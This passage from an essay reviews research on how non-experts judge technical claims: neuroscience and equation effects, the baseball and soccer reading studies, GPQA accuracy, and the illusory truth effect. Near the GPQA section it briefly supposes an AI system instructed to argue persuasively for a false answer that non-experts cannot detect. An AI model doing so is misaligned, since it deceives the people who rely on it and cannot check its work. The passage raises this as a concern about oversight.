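The exercise might instead work by exposing what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand something until they try to explain it. A vague sentence might give readers a feeling of insight that disappears when they try to say what the insight is. By itself, though, this explanation predicts that ratings of scientific nonsense should fall too, since a layperson who tries to explain the sentence about the orbit will fail at least as badly.

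The difference may lie in what she blames for the failure. If she cannot explain a sentence in plain English, she has reason to suspect the sentence, but if the sentence is about physics, she can blame her ignorance of physics instead. She will only do so if she assumes that a competent person wrote it, so this explanation depends on trust in the source as well as on missing knowledge.

An experiment could test whether the obstacle is missing knowledge or trust. If it is missing knowledge, explaining the nonsense should lower physicists' ratings of it but not laypeople's, whoever the supposed author is. If it is trust, laypeople's ratings should also fall once they learn that the author has no scientific standing. Naming a headline's outlet made no difference in Pennycook and Rand's surveys, so the name of a source may matter less than expected. But technical vocabulary suggests an expert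 author even when no name appears, so that cue is harder to hide.

Missing knowledge does not explain the fake news result so easily. Most adults know enough to reject many false headlines, and extra time helped participants do so in the experiment by Bago, Rand and Pennycook. Having to explain a judgment may itself be responsible, because it requires people to produce reasons for what they already think, while reconsidering a headline may lead them to look for faults in it. A person who believes a false story about a politician will usually have some reasons ready, such as other things she has heard about him. This is speculation, but it fits Stupple and colleagues' point about people who justify a wrong first answer.

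Littrell told Kara-Yakoubian that he and his colleagues had earlier found a "bullshit blind spot", in which people who are bad at detecting nonsense think they are better at it than average. These people have the most to gain from explaining their judgments but are probably the least likely to do it unprompted.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) compared readers with different amounts of training. Participants read short descriptions of real psychological findings, each followed by an explanation that they rated from −3 to +3. Some explanations were good, and others merely restated the finding. The researchers added irrelevant information about the brain to some of each kind.

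One of their 18 findings was the "curse of knowledge". People who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, so someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80 percent of people know this when only 50 percent do. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The neuroscience version of each explanation began with a statement that brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

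The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to circular ones. Adding neuroscience made circular explanations more satisfying to the novices and students but not to the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added. Taking a course was apparently not enough to protect the students, although a group of 22 gives only a rough estimate.

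Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, saw two problems with this design. The neuroscience made the explanations longer, and people may prefer longer explanations. It also interrupted the circular explanations. The original wording, that the curse happens because people make more mistakes about others, is plainly a restatement, but the added neuroscience put that restatement in a separate sentence, where it was harder to recognise. The researchers therefore left the explanations intact and put the irrelevant sentence at the end.

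The effect persisted. In the first experiment, 91 undergraduates rated good explanations 0.70 points higher than circular ones on a seven-point scale, and rated explanations with neuroscience 0.88 points higher than those without. On these averages, a circular explanation that mentioned the brain was rated slightly higher than a good one that did not. In the second experiment, the advantage of neuroscience over no added sentence was smaller (0.48 points), and the quality of the explanation mattered more (0.80 points).

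Length does not account for the whole effect, because irrelevant neuroscience also scored higher than other irrelevant sentences. It scored 0.31 points higher than social science in the second experiment (90 students) and 0.53 points higher in the third (96 students). In the third, it also scored 0.33 points higher than sentences from genetics, physics, computer science and other hard sciences. Adding pictures of brains made no difference.

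Nearly all the students also took the CRT, and most took two logical reasoning tests made up of syllogisms, in which people decide whether a conclusion follows from two premises. One test used familiar subjects and the other used made-up words. The table shows how scores on each test correlated with two differences in the students' ratings. For the "quality" columns, the difference is how much higher a student rated good explanations than circular ones. For the "neuroscience" columns, it is how much higher a student rated explanations with irrelevant neuroscience than those with irrelevant social science, so a negative correlation there means that better reasoners were less swayed by the neuroscience.

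| | Quality, experiment 2 | Quality, experiment 3 | Neuroscience, experiment 2 | Neuroscience, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | 0.23 | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Familiar syllogisms | 0.27 | 0.20 | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| Made-up syllogisms | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.06 |

Better reasoners were somewhat better at telling real explanations from restatements, but the neuroscience swayed them about as much as it swayed weaker reasoners.

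This makes sense if the two faults call for different abilities. A patient reader can discover that an explanation is circular by comparing it with the finding above it, much as the lawyer can check the failure rate of the welded joints. To dismiss the neuroscience, the reader has to understand that knowing which part of the brain is active doesn't tell her why people misjudge what others know. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest that many laypeople instead see the brain as the best explanation of anything mental. A reader who holds this belief, which Stanovich would call contaminated mindware, will draw on it when she thinks hard about the explanation, and may end up more impressed.

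The evidence that analytic thinking gives no protection is weaker than the evidence that neuroscience impresses people. With about 90 students, a study can easily miss a true correlation of 0.2. Each student's susceptibility was also measured as the difference between two averages of six ratings each, and the noise in that measure pulls correlations towards zero. In the second experiment, one of the six correlations tested was significant, at −0.24. In the first experiment, none of the three tests predicted even the ability to tell good explanations from circular ones, which suggests that the measures there were too crude to detect much.

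### Replications with more people and more experts

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, first described a demonstration that one of them had run since 2008 in a lecture for biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen. Each of the 887 students rated one version of the curse of knowledge explanation from −2 to +2. The good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it. The circular one scored −0.04 without neuroscience and 0.07 with it. The added neuroscience hardly impressed these students, who had some training in a neighbouring science, and it made them like the good explanation less.

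Results varied so much from one year's class to the next that the overall pattern became stable only after about 400 students. That is a reason to be cautious about all the smaller studies here, including the original one with 48 experts.

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Each rated up to four explanations of different findings. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. The table gives rough estimates, calculated from the fitted model, of how much the neuroscience sentence multiplied the odds of a higher rating at each level of expertise. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, and 1 means there was no effect.

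| Expertise | Participants | Effect of irrelevant neuroscience on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

Replacing a circular explanation with a good one also doubled the odds, so for people whose education ended with high school, an irrelevant mention of the brain had about as much effect as a good explanation.

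The figures look smoother than the underlying data because the model assumes that the effect changes by the same factor at every step. The lower steps of the scale also measure general education, and only the top two measure training in neuroscience. People chose how much education to get, and those who go on to a doctorate differ from those who don't in many ways besides what they have learned. A randomised experiment that taught some people neuroscience would provide far better evidence on whether knowledge itself offers protection.

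Väth and colleagues also expected experts to be better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but found no reliable evidence that they were. Some experts with years in academia gave circular explanations two or three points out of three. The researchers suggest that expertise can make people overconfident in their understanding. Their data may also have been too noisy to show an advantage, because differences between the 18 findings affected ratings about as much as explanation quality did. In an earlier study they cite, by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, experts rated good explanations much higher than bad ones, with averages of 1.53 and −0.66.

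### Satisfying is not the same as true

Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments on irrelevant neuroscience, which found a mild effect on laypeople of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was about 0.28 standard deviations when people rated how good or satisfying an explanation was, or how well they understood it, but only about 0.09 when they said whether they agreed with or believed the material. Small studies with no effect were suspiciously rare, so some may have gone unpublished and the true averages may be lower.

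Most of these experiments did not measure truth discernment. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues told their students that all the findings came from solid, replicable research and that only the explanations varied in quality. A mention of the frontal lobe could make an explanation more satisfying to a student without changing her mind about any fact. The neuroscience experiments are therefore better evidence about what impresses people than about what deceives them.

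### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and came to suspect that researchers there admired equations they could not assess. For *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), he recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers who reported a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job applicants, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

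Eriksson added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. For each worker, he subtracted the rating of the unchanged abstract from the rating of the one with the equation. Half the workers saw the equation in one abstract and half in the other, so any general preference for one topic cancelled out.

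| Field of degree | People | Rating advantage of the equation | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The equation raised ratings among people from the humanities, social science and education, but had no detectable effect among people from mathematics, science and technology. Eriksson had only 16 people from medicine, too few to tell which pattern they followed.

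Experience reading research did not protect people. The most experienced workers, who had read over 100 reports, were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read 10 to 100. This is expected if protection comes from knowing some mathematics, but hard to explain if it comes from a general habit of reading research critically.

However, readers did not strictly need mathematics to catch the problem, since they could have noticed that the abstract never mentioned sequential effects. Perhaps many workers did notice but assumed that the full paper would explain the connection, as laypeople may also do with scientific nonsense. Eriksson mentions a possible explanation, the "guru effect", which is anthropologist Dan Sperber's idea that people tend to be impressed by what they do not understand, whatever the subject. Even the people with technical degrees did not clearly mark the abstract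 down, although Eriksson thinks that an unintelligible sentence should lower its rating.

Eriksson did not test anyone's mathematical skill, and he notes that something other than training might explain the difference between fields. People who choose to study engineering may already defer less to equations, or may think differently in other ways. Participants, recruited through an advertisement for postgraduates, also reported their own degrees, so some may have exaggerated their qualifications.

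### What readers go by when they lack the knowledge

Readers who cannot assess the content of a text judge it by whatever features they can see. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists several features that make explanations more attractive regardless of their accuracy. It draws on earlier experiments showing that people prefer explanations that are longer, include more causes, or attach an empty label to the thing they are supposed to explain. People also like explanations in terms of purpose, even for natural phenomena that have none.

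*Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found in an experiment with 322 people that length had its own effect, with longer explanations of psychological findings being more satisfying. Väth and colleagues cite this study among several showing that length does not fully explain why neuroscience appeals to people.

Some cues that seem likely to matter have little or no effect. In another of their experiments, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that technical jargon about the brain added nothing to the effect of simply mentioning the brain. Brain pictures became famous as a persuasive device after a 2008 study by McCabe and Castel, in which people thought better of the reasoning in an article when a brain scan accompanied it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated that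 study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found that the picture made little difference. The articles already discussed the brain, though, which may be why the picture added little.

Detail is often a sensible cue, because people who know a subject well usually have more to say about it. The cue fails when a writer can supply the detail without the knowledge, as Eriksson did with his equation.

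### Strong arguments and long ones

*Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) tested whether people who know less about a topic rely more on a message's length and less on its content. The researchers gave 120 psychology students two minutes to list everything they believed to be true about preserving the environment and another two to list relevant things they had done. They used the total number of items as a measure of how much each student could recall. One or two weeks later, the students read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preservation, which most of them favoured.

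The interview came in four versions, combining strong or weak arguments with long or short ones. The strong arguments cited evidence from sources such as the Wall Street Journal, and the weak ones relied on sources such as the opinion of a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company. Long arguments ran to about 160 words each and short ones to about 75, with essentially the same content. The table shows the students' opinions afterwards, adjusted for their opinions beforehand, on a scale from 1 (very favourable to preservation) to 15 (very unfavourable). The average before the interview was 2.2, so higher numbers mean the interview persuaded people more.

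| Items listed | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 7 or more | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Students who had listed the most were more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones, and length made almost no difference to them. Those who had listed the least were more persuaded by the long version, and strong arguments persuaded them no more than weak ones. Students who had listed more also changed their minds less overall.

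These differences are less certain than they look. The study divided 120 students into twelve groups of 8 to 14. Direct comparisons within the best-informed and least-informed groups matched the researchers' predictions. But the overall test of whether the effect of argument strength depended on stored information fell just short of significance (p < 0.07), and the same test for length was further from it (p < 0.17).

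The less informed students could tell strong arguments from weak ones when asked. On a 15-point index of how sound the message was, they rated strong versions about 10.5 and weak versions about 6.4, almost the same as the best-informed students did. But here too, ratings of quality did not predict what people went on to believe. Wood and colleagues suggest that the less informed students noticed superficial signs of quality, such as statistics and respectable sources, but were not confident enough in their judgment to base their opinions on it.

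The students who listed more may have been cleverer or more motivated in general. To check this, the researchers tried to predict opinion change from how much the same students had listed about a different topic, psychological research, and found no relationship. The advantage was therefore probably specific to the topic. It could still have come partly from interest, since people in a pretest who listed more about the environment also cared more about it.

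The measure was also the number of items a student listed, whether or not they were accurate, so a student who listed eight mistaken beliefs about the environment would have scored as well informed.

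## Able people outside their subject: baseball texts and graduate science questions

Wood and colleagues sorted students by how much they could recall about the environment, but they did not test the students' ability. To separate knowledge from ability, researchers need some people who are able but know little about a subject, and others who are less able but know it well. Such people are hard to find in school subjects, where the most able children usually know the most. They are easier to find in sport, because many children who struggle at school follow a team closely.

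### Baseball

Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, gave a 42-question baseball quiz to all 624 seventh and eighth graders at a Wisconsin middle school. Teachers read the questions aloud so that poor reading would not lower a child's score. Recht and Leslie then chose 64 children who scored in the top or bottom 30 percent on both the quiz and a standard reading comprehension test, with 16 children for each combination of high or low baseball knowledge and high or low reading ability.

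Each child silently read a five-part, 625-word account of half an inning between the Milwaukee Brewers and the Detroit Tigers. After each part, the child re-enacted the play with wooden figures on a model field and retold it aloud. After a short chat about school, the child summarised the whole passage. The researchers had divided the text into 197 simple ideas and counted how many each child got right.

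| | Correct moves on the model field (of 40) | Ideas retold (of 197) | Ideas in the summary (of 197) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers, high knowledge | 31.4 | 131.5 | 35.3 |
| Poor readers, high knowledge | 27.5 | 113.8 | 30.4 |
| Good readers, low knowledge | 18.8 | 68.4 | 14.5 |
| Poor readers, low knowledge | 13.9 | 48.4 | 12.8 |

Poor readers who knew baseball did far better on a baseball text than good readers who did not know the game. When retelling the text, readers who knew baseball included about 64 more ideas on average than those who did not, while good readers included about 19 more than poor readers.

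Reading ability probably did help in Recht and Leslie's study, about a third as much as knowledge of baseball. They overstated their result when they concluded that good readers who knew little about baseball could recall no more than poor readers who knew little. They tested eight measures jointly, and because the joint test for ability narrowly missed significance, they did not test the measures one at a time. Rough 95 percent intervals, calculated from their published averages and standard deviations, are about 5 to 33 for the good readers' advantage of 19 ideas and about 1.6 to 7.2 for their advantage of 4.4 moves on the model field.

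Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn (2020) argue in *Some context on context* that the study cannot show the relative importance of reading skill. Its groups of 16 were too small to detect modest differences, and the researchers excluded the weakest readers by requiring a reasonable vocabulary score. They are right that failing to find an effect is poor evidence that there isn't one. But they also claim that the two groups of readers did not differ in skill, although the children came from opposite ends of a comprehension test. They compare the group averages in their chart using standard deviations, which measure how much individual children varied. The uncertainty in the average of 16 children is only a quarter of the standard deviation.

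Wexler reports in *Clearing Up Misconceptions About "the Baseball Study"* that the reading researchers Reynolds and Hattan also consider such passages unfair because they are full of jargon and because boys tend to know more about baseball. The worry about boys is reasonable, since boys and girls might have differed in their interest in the passage as well as their knowledge. In Recht and Leslie's sample, 22 of the 32 knowledgeable children were boys, compared with 10 of the 32 others. The jargon is less of a problem, because a passage that assumes its readers know the terms is a fair model of a technical argument. Wexler, a journalist who campaigns for schools to teach more content, replies that texts on molecular biology are also full of terms that outsiders do not know.

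### Soccer, and contradictions in a story

Schneider, Körkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, planted contradictions in their text, which brought the task closer to judging whether a claim is true than remembering a story is. In their first experiment, 576 German children in the third, fifth and seventh grades took a 13-question soccer quiz and a test of verbal ability. The researchers counted children with 8 or more correct answers as experts and split the sample into higher and lower ability at the middle score.

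The children listened twice to a story about a young player's important match while following a written copy. Most of it was easy to read, but the writers had left out some information that the children had to infer and had included some contradictions. For instance, the story first described the hero as a fast player and later as a slow one. About 15 minutes later, the children answered questions about details, missing information and contradictions. In a second experiment, 185 children heard the same story and recalled as much of it as they could. The table shows the averages for seventh graders, with recall scores taken from the second experiment.

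| | Details (of 4) | Inferences (of 3) | Contradictions found (of 3) | Ideas recalled (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, higher ability | 2.73 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 19.0 |
| Experts, lower ability | 3.02 | 2.59 | 1.11 | 19.8 |
| Novices, higher ability | 2.48 | 1.99 | 0.88 | 13.1 |
| Novices, lower ability | 2.63 | 1.72 | 0.77 | 13.5 |

Knowledge made a clear difference on every measure, while ability had almost no effect on most of them. In the second experiment, ability typically explained 1 to 3 percent of the differences between children, while soccer knowledge usually explained more than 25 percent.

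The exception was finding contradictions. Among seventh graders, knowledge was associated with finding about 0.48 more contradictions and ability with about 0.25 more, and the abler children did reliably better. The illustrative model would predict this, since a child needs no knowledge of soccer to see that a player cannot be both fast and sluggish. General ability mattered more on this measure, the closest to judging truth, than on the others, but the estimate is rough because the story had only three contradictions.

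Knowledge of soccer also helped children find contradictions, even though they could have spotted some without it. Perhaps children who followed the game easily had more attention left for checking the story, or the other contradictions may have required some knowledge of soccer. Even the most able experts missed half of the contradictions.

The novices were also worse at predicting how much they would remember. Among seventh graders, novices' predictions were off by nearly half of the number they recalled, compared with 14 to 23 percent for experts. Part of this gap exists because novices recalled less, so an error of the same size was a larger share of their total. The rest may exist because people outside their subject are worse at judging how much of a text they have taken in.

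Schneider and colleagues were cautious about their result. They noted that in an earlier study by Bransford and others, more able fifth graders did clearly better on a passage about robots, a harder text on a topic none of the children knew much about. They suggested that general ability matters more when the text is difficult and the reader knows little. An outsider reading a technical argument is in that position, so the soccer experiments may understate how much her ability would help.

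### Whether later studies agree

Wexler reports that the reading researcher Timothy Shanahan liked the baseball study but called it a one-off. Reynolds and Hattan's team has since counted 19 studies on baseball knowledge and comprehension, published between 1978 and 2018. In one of them, a 1987 experiment with adults by Walker, less able people who knew baseball again recalled more than able people who did not. In *The Knowledge Base and Text Recall* (1989), Schneider and Körkel retested children about a year after a similar soccer study and found that performance still depended more on knowledge than on ability.

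Studies agree less on whether knowledge fully makes up for lower ability. In *Expertise, aptitude, and strategic remembering*, Schneider and Bjorklund had children sort and recall items related to soccer. Less able experts did as well as able novices but worse than able experts, so ability still had an effect.

Researchers have proposed three ways knowledge might combine with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. In a compensatory model, working memory matters less to people who know a lot. In a building blocks model, each adds a separate benefit. In a rich-get-richer model, people with more working memory benefit more from what they know. *Effects of Working Memory Capacity and Domain* recounts that Hambrick and Engle's 2002 experiment supported the rich-get-richer model, but later work by Hambrick and Oswald supported building blocks. Hahn and Kellogg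 (2018) add some evidence for compensation. In a study of geologists mapping bedrock, spatial ability predicted skill only among those who knew less geology. Experienced pilots also relied less on working memory.

The formula d·r in the first section multiplies knowledge by reflection, so it predicts a rich-get-richer pattern, in which reflection helps more when people know more. Recht and Leslie's figures fit the building blocks model better, in which the effects of knowledge and ability add. Good readers retold about 18 more ideas than poor readers among children who knew baseball, and 20 more among those who did not. A formula for judging claims does not have to fit retelling, since a child can remember parts of a story without knowing anything about baseball. But if knowledge and ability also add when people judge arguments, a clever outsider would do better than the formula predicts.

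The effect of knowledge also depends on how much the text explains. In *Learning from History Text*, Voss and Silfies (1996) found that reading skill predicted learning from a history text that spelled out causes, while prior knowledge predicted learning from one that left them out. In *A trading relationship between reading skill and domain knowledge*, Colwell Adams, Bell and Perfetti (1995) found that reading skill and knowledge both contribute to children's comprehension.

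A little knowledge may not help much. O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini (2019), in *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, tested 3,534 high school students on background knowledge and then on how well they understood texts about ecology. Below a certain score on the knowledge test, students who knew more understood only slightly more (a standardised slope of 0.18). Above it, the relationship was strong (0.81). Knowing certain words, such as "ecosystem" and "habitat", was especially useful for predicting whether a student scored above this threshold. If understanding arguments requires a similar threshold of knowledge, reading one or two encyclopedia entries might not be enough for the lawyer to follow a dispute about stainless steel.

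Most of these studies measure knowledge people already have, so something else about knowledgeable children could explain part of the result. Teaching the knowledge is a better test. EducationHQ, an Australian news site, describes an experiment by Reid Smith and colleagues in which 73 second-year primary pupils learned about a topic before reading texts on it. Both stronger and weaker readers then made more accurate inferences. But the weaker readers learned less from the same lessons, and their comprehension dropped further when the reading was delayed. Ability affected their reading partly by affecting how much they learned, as one would expect if thinking well helps people learn.

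### Arguments that a reader cannot follow

A person has to understand what an argument claims before she can look for faults in it. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn illustrate how comprehension can fail with a classic study by Bransford and Johnson. Its participants heard a passage about arranging things into piles, perhaps going elsewhere for lack of facilities, and taking care not to do too much at once. They knew all the words, but few people would guess that the passage describes washing clothes. In a companion experiment, people understood and remembered more of a similar passage if they first saw a picture that explained it. Seeing the picture afterwards did not help.

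This complicates the advice to distrust what one cannot explain. In the previous section, readers who failed to explain "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" could reasonably suspect the sentence. Readers also fail to explain the laundry passage, although every statement in it is sensible. Someone who rejects whatever she cannot explain will reject true technical arguments along with nonsense, which raises her acceptance threshold without making her better at telling them apart.

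Partial understanding may be riskier, because it can feel complete. An outsider who follows nine of the ten steps in an argument will probably feel that she has understood it. If the tenth step depends on a false premise that only a specialist would recognise, the clarity of the other nine may even reassure her.

### Graduate science questions

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which Rein and colleagues published in 2023, tests a much abler group. Specialists wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with doctorates in the relevant field, or working towards them, answered 65 percent correctly, or 74 percent after an adjustment for errors they recognised afterwards. Skilled non-experts answered 34 percent correctly, compared with the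 25 percent expected from guessing, although they had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes per question on average.

The non-experts had or were pursuing doctorates in other fields, so comparing them with the experts is like comparing good readers who knew baseball with good readers who did not. The non-experts were presumably about as able as the experts and differed from them mostly in domain knowledge. Unlike the children who read the baseball texts, they could look things up.

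We can correct for guessing with the formula from the first section. With four options, g is 0.25, so an accuracy of 0.34 corresponds to settling 12 percent of the questions and guessing on the rest. The experts' accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to settling 53 percent. These figures are rough, because people who can rule out one or two options will guess correctly more than a quarter of the time. The experts still missed 35 percent of the questions, and people sometimes fail to use knowledge they have.

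An invented question, like those in GPQA but easier, may help explain what the non-experts lacked. Some molecules come in two mirror-image forms, which chemists label R and S. A chemist treats pure (R)-2-bromobutane with sodium azide in the solvent DMF, then treats the product with hydrogen over a palladium catalyst. What is the main final product?

1. (R)-butan-2-amine
2. (S)-butan-2-amine
3. An equal mixture of the R and S amines
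4. But-2-ene, which contains no nitrogen

The second option is correct. In the first step, the azide attaches from the side opposite the bromine as the bromine leaves, which reverses the molecule's arrangement. In the second step, hydrogen turns the azide into an amine without changing the arrangement.

A careful physicist who remembers no organic chemistry might reason that nothing in the description reverses anything, so the product must still be R. Or she might decide that chemical reactions are random and choose the equal mixture. She could not detect a mistake in either line of thought by going over it again. If someone told her the two facts about the steps, she could easily deduce the answer.

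Those premises are hard to look up, because she has to know that the direction of attack matters before she can search for it, and the pages that discuss it are written for readers who already know the vocabulary. Like the history texts that omit causes, these pages leave out what a specialist would fill in. Harder questions require several such facts and the judgment to tell which apply, and a person who is wrong about one may not notice.

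### From answering questions to judging arguments

There are several reasons not to conclude from GPQA that able people are nearly helpless outside their fields.

The writers made the questions hard even for people with a search engine, so ordinary questions in chemistry or biology would presumably produce a smaller gap between experts and non-experts. The selection problem is worse in GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Diamond includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-expert checkers answered incorrectly. The two groups' scores on those questions would therefore differ widely even if many of the results were due to chance.

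If three people guess at random on a large set of four-option questions, about 42 percent of the questions will have no correct guess, 42 percent will have one, and 16 percent will have two or three. If a researcher then keeps only the questions that at least two of the three got wrong, the guessers' accuracy on those questions will be about 17 percent, below the 25 percent expected across the full set. For the same reason, measuring how well non-experts do on Diamond would require giving the questions to new people.

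Answering a question also differs from judging an argument about it. The non-experts had to find the premises themselves, whereas someone judging an argument is given them. This could make the task easier, because they can check each step separately and may find a contradiction or an arithmetic error, as the abler seventh graders did in the soccer story. Researchers who study debate hope to help non-expert judges in a similar way, by having a second speaker point out the faults. But an argument can also make the task harder. If a confident adviser tells the physicist that the azide takes the bromine's place and leaves the arrangement unchanged, she has a reason to pick the wrong answer when she might otherwise have been undecided.

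People with doctorates are not necessarily good at searching, which is a separate skill. Some of the non-experts' failures may reflect poor searching, which a short course could improve, but GPQA's overall scores do not distinguish these failures from those caused by missing knowledge. The result from O'Reilly and colleagues suggests that better searching would help least in fields where the searcher falls below the knowledge threshold, since she could find the right page and still not understand it.

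Even with these qualifications, GPQA is good evidence that high general ability, time and a search engine are a poor substitute for specialist knowledge on hard questions. It is much weaker evidence about how often able non-specialists would accept a false argument.

AI systems have meanwhile reached the experts' level on these questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that GPT-4 scored 39 percent on Diamond when the benchmark appeared. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its own GPT-6 Astra scored 96 percent. The questions have been public for years, so some of them may have been in the training data. They are also short exam questions, and a system that does well on them may still make mistakes in open-ended work.

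A system that scores 96 percent gets about 8 of the 198 questions wrong. Someone without the relevant knowledge can't reliably tell which 8, so she usually does best to accept the system's answer. That works only while the system is trying to answer correctly. If someone has instructed it to argue for a false option, she will have to judge its expert-level arguments with little more than her general ability.

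## Knowledge and reasoning left unused: repeated falsehoods, doctors and faulty AI answers

The non-experts who attempted GPQA failed mostly because they did not know enough about the subject, but people also make mistakes about things they know. In *Fact or Fake?*, Fazio asks readers how many animals Moses took on the ark. Many people try to answer without noticing that the story is about Noah. In one experiment, students at Duke University missed the error in 41 percent of such questions, even though the researchers counted only students who later showed they knew the correct fact.

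Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, calls such lapses knowledge neglect, meaning that a person has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it to spot an error. She argues that because most of what we hear is true, we rarely search our memory for conflicts and instead accept statements that seem good enough. Moses seems good enough because he, like Noah, appears in the early books of the Bible. Readers would presumably notice if the question named Napoleon.

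### Repeated statements

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first showed it in 1977 by having people rate trivia statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time, and people came to rate these as truer than the new ones. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people treat that ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth.

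In 2015, Fazio and three colleagues found that repetition raised students' belief in false statements even when the students knew enough to reject them. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition had this effect only when people did not know the answer. In the study, students read a list of statements and rated how interesting they were. They then rated the truth of a longer list that mixed these statements with new ones. Some of the false statements contradicted facts that most students know, such as one that described a sari as the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Finally, the students took a multiple-choice quiz on the same facts, which allowed the researchers to look separately at the false statements that each student knew enough to reject.

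The quiz is a generous test of knowledge, because it is easier to pick "kilt" from a list than to think of it unprompted while reading about saris. Some correct answers must also have been lucky guesses. But the finding also holds for basic facts. In a later experiment that Fazio describes, Vanderbilt undergraduates were more likely to believe that the part of a plant that grows underground is the stem when the claim was repeated.

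Fazio and colleagues compared two models of what happens in a person's mind. In the knowledge-first model, she searches her memory and relies on fluency only if she finds nothing. In the fluency-first model, she sometimes accepts a statement because it feels familiar and never consults her memory. In simplified form, let F be the probability that fluency leads her to answer "true", K the probability that she retrieves the relevant fact when she looks for it, and G the probability that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. The probability that she accepts a false statement is then

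knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose K is 0.8, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. These invented numbers show how far apart the models' predictions are.

| | New false statement | Repeated false statement | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | 11% | 13% | 2 points |
| Fluency first | 19% | 37% | 18 points |

If people consulted their knowledge first, repetition would hardly matter for facts they know well. In a second experiment, with true-or-false answers, the fluency-first model described the students' answers better. The students still used what they knew. Even in the fluency-first row, the person rejects most repeated falsehoods, and Fazio says prior knowledge helps people judge what is true but doesn't protect them from the effect of repetition.

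### Whether clever or reflective people resist repetition

De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, in *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences*, looked for people who were less susceptible to the effect. They ran seven studies with 2,196 people in total. In the first, 207 psychology students took a 12-minute intelligence test and read 20 trivia statements after a warning that some were false. Five to seven days later, they judged 20 statements, half of them repeated. The students called 64 percent of the repeated statements true and 42 percent of the new ones. In all five studies that used true-or-false answers, the gap was between 9 and 22 percentage points.

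Across the studies, the researchers measured fluid intelligence, verbal intelligence, desire for firm answers, and preference for intuition or deliberation. Three of the studies, with 1,258 people, used the CRT. None of these measures reliably predicted who was more affected by repetition. By Bayes factors, the results were about 21 times as likely if cognitive ability was unrelated to the effect as if it was related. The corresponding figure for the CRT was about 8.

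A weak relationship could still exist, because the measure of susceptibility was noisy, as in the neuroscience experiments. The first study measured susceptibility with only 20 judgments per student, which by a rough calculation would make any true correlation look about a third weaker than it is, and the Bayes factors do not correct for this.

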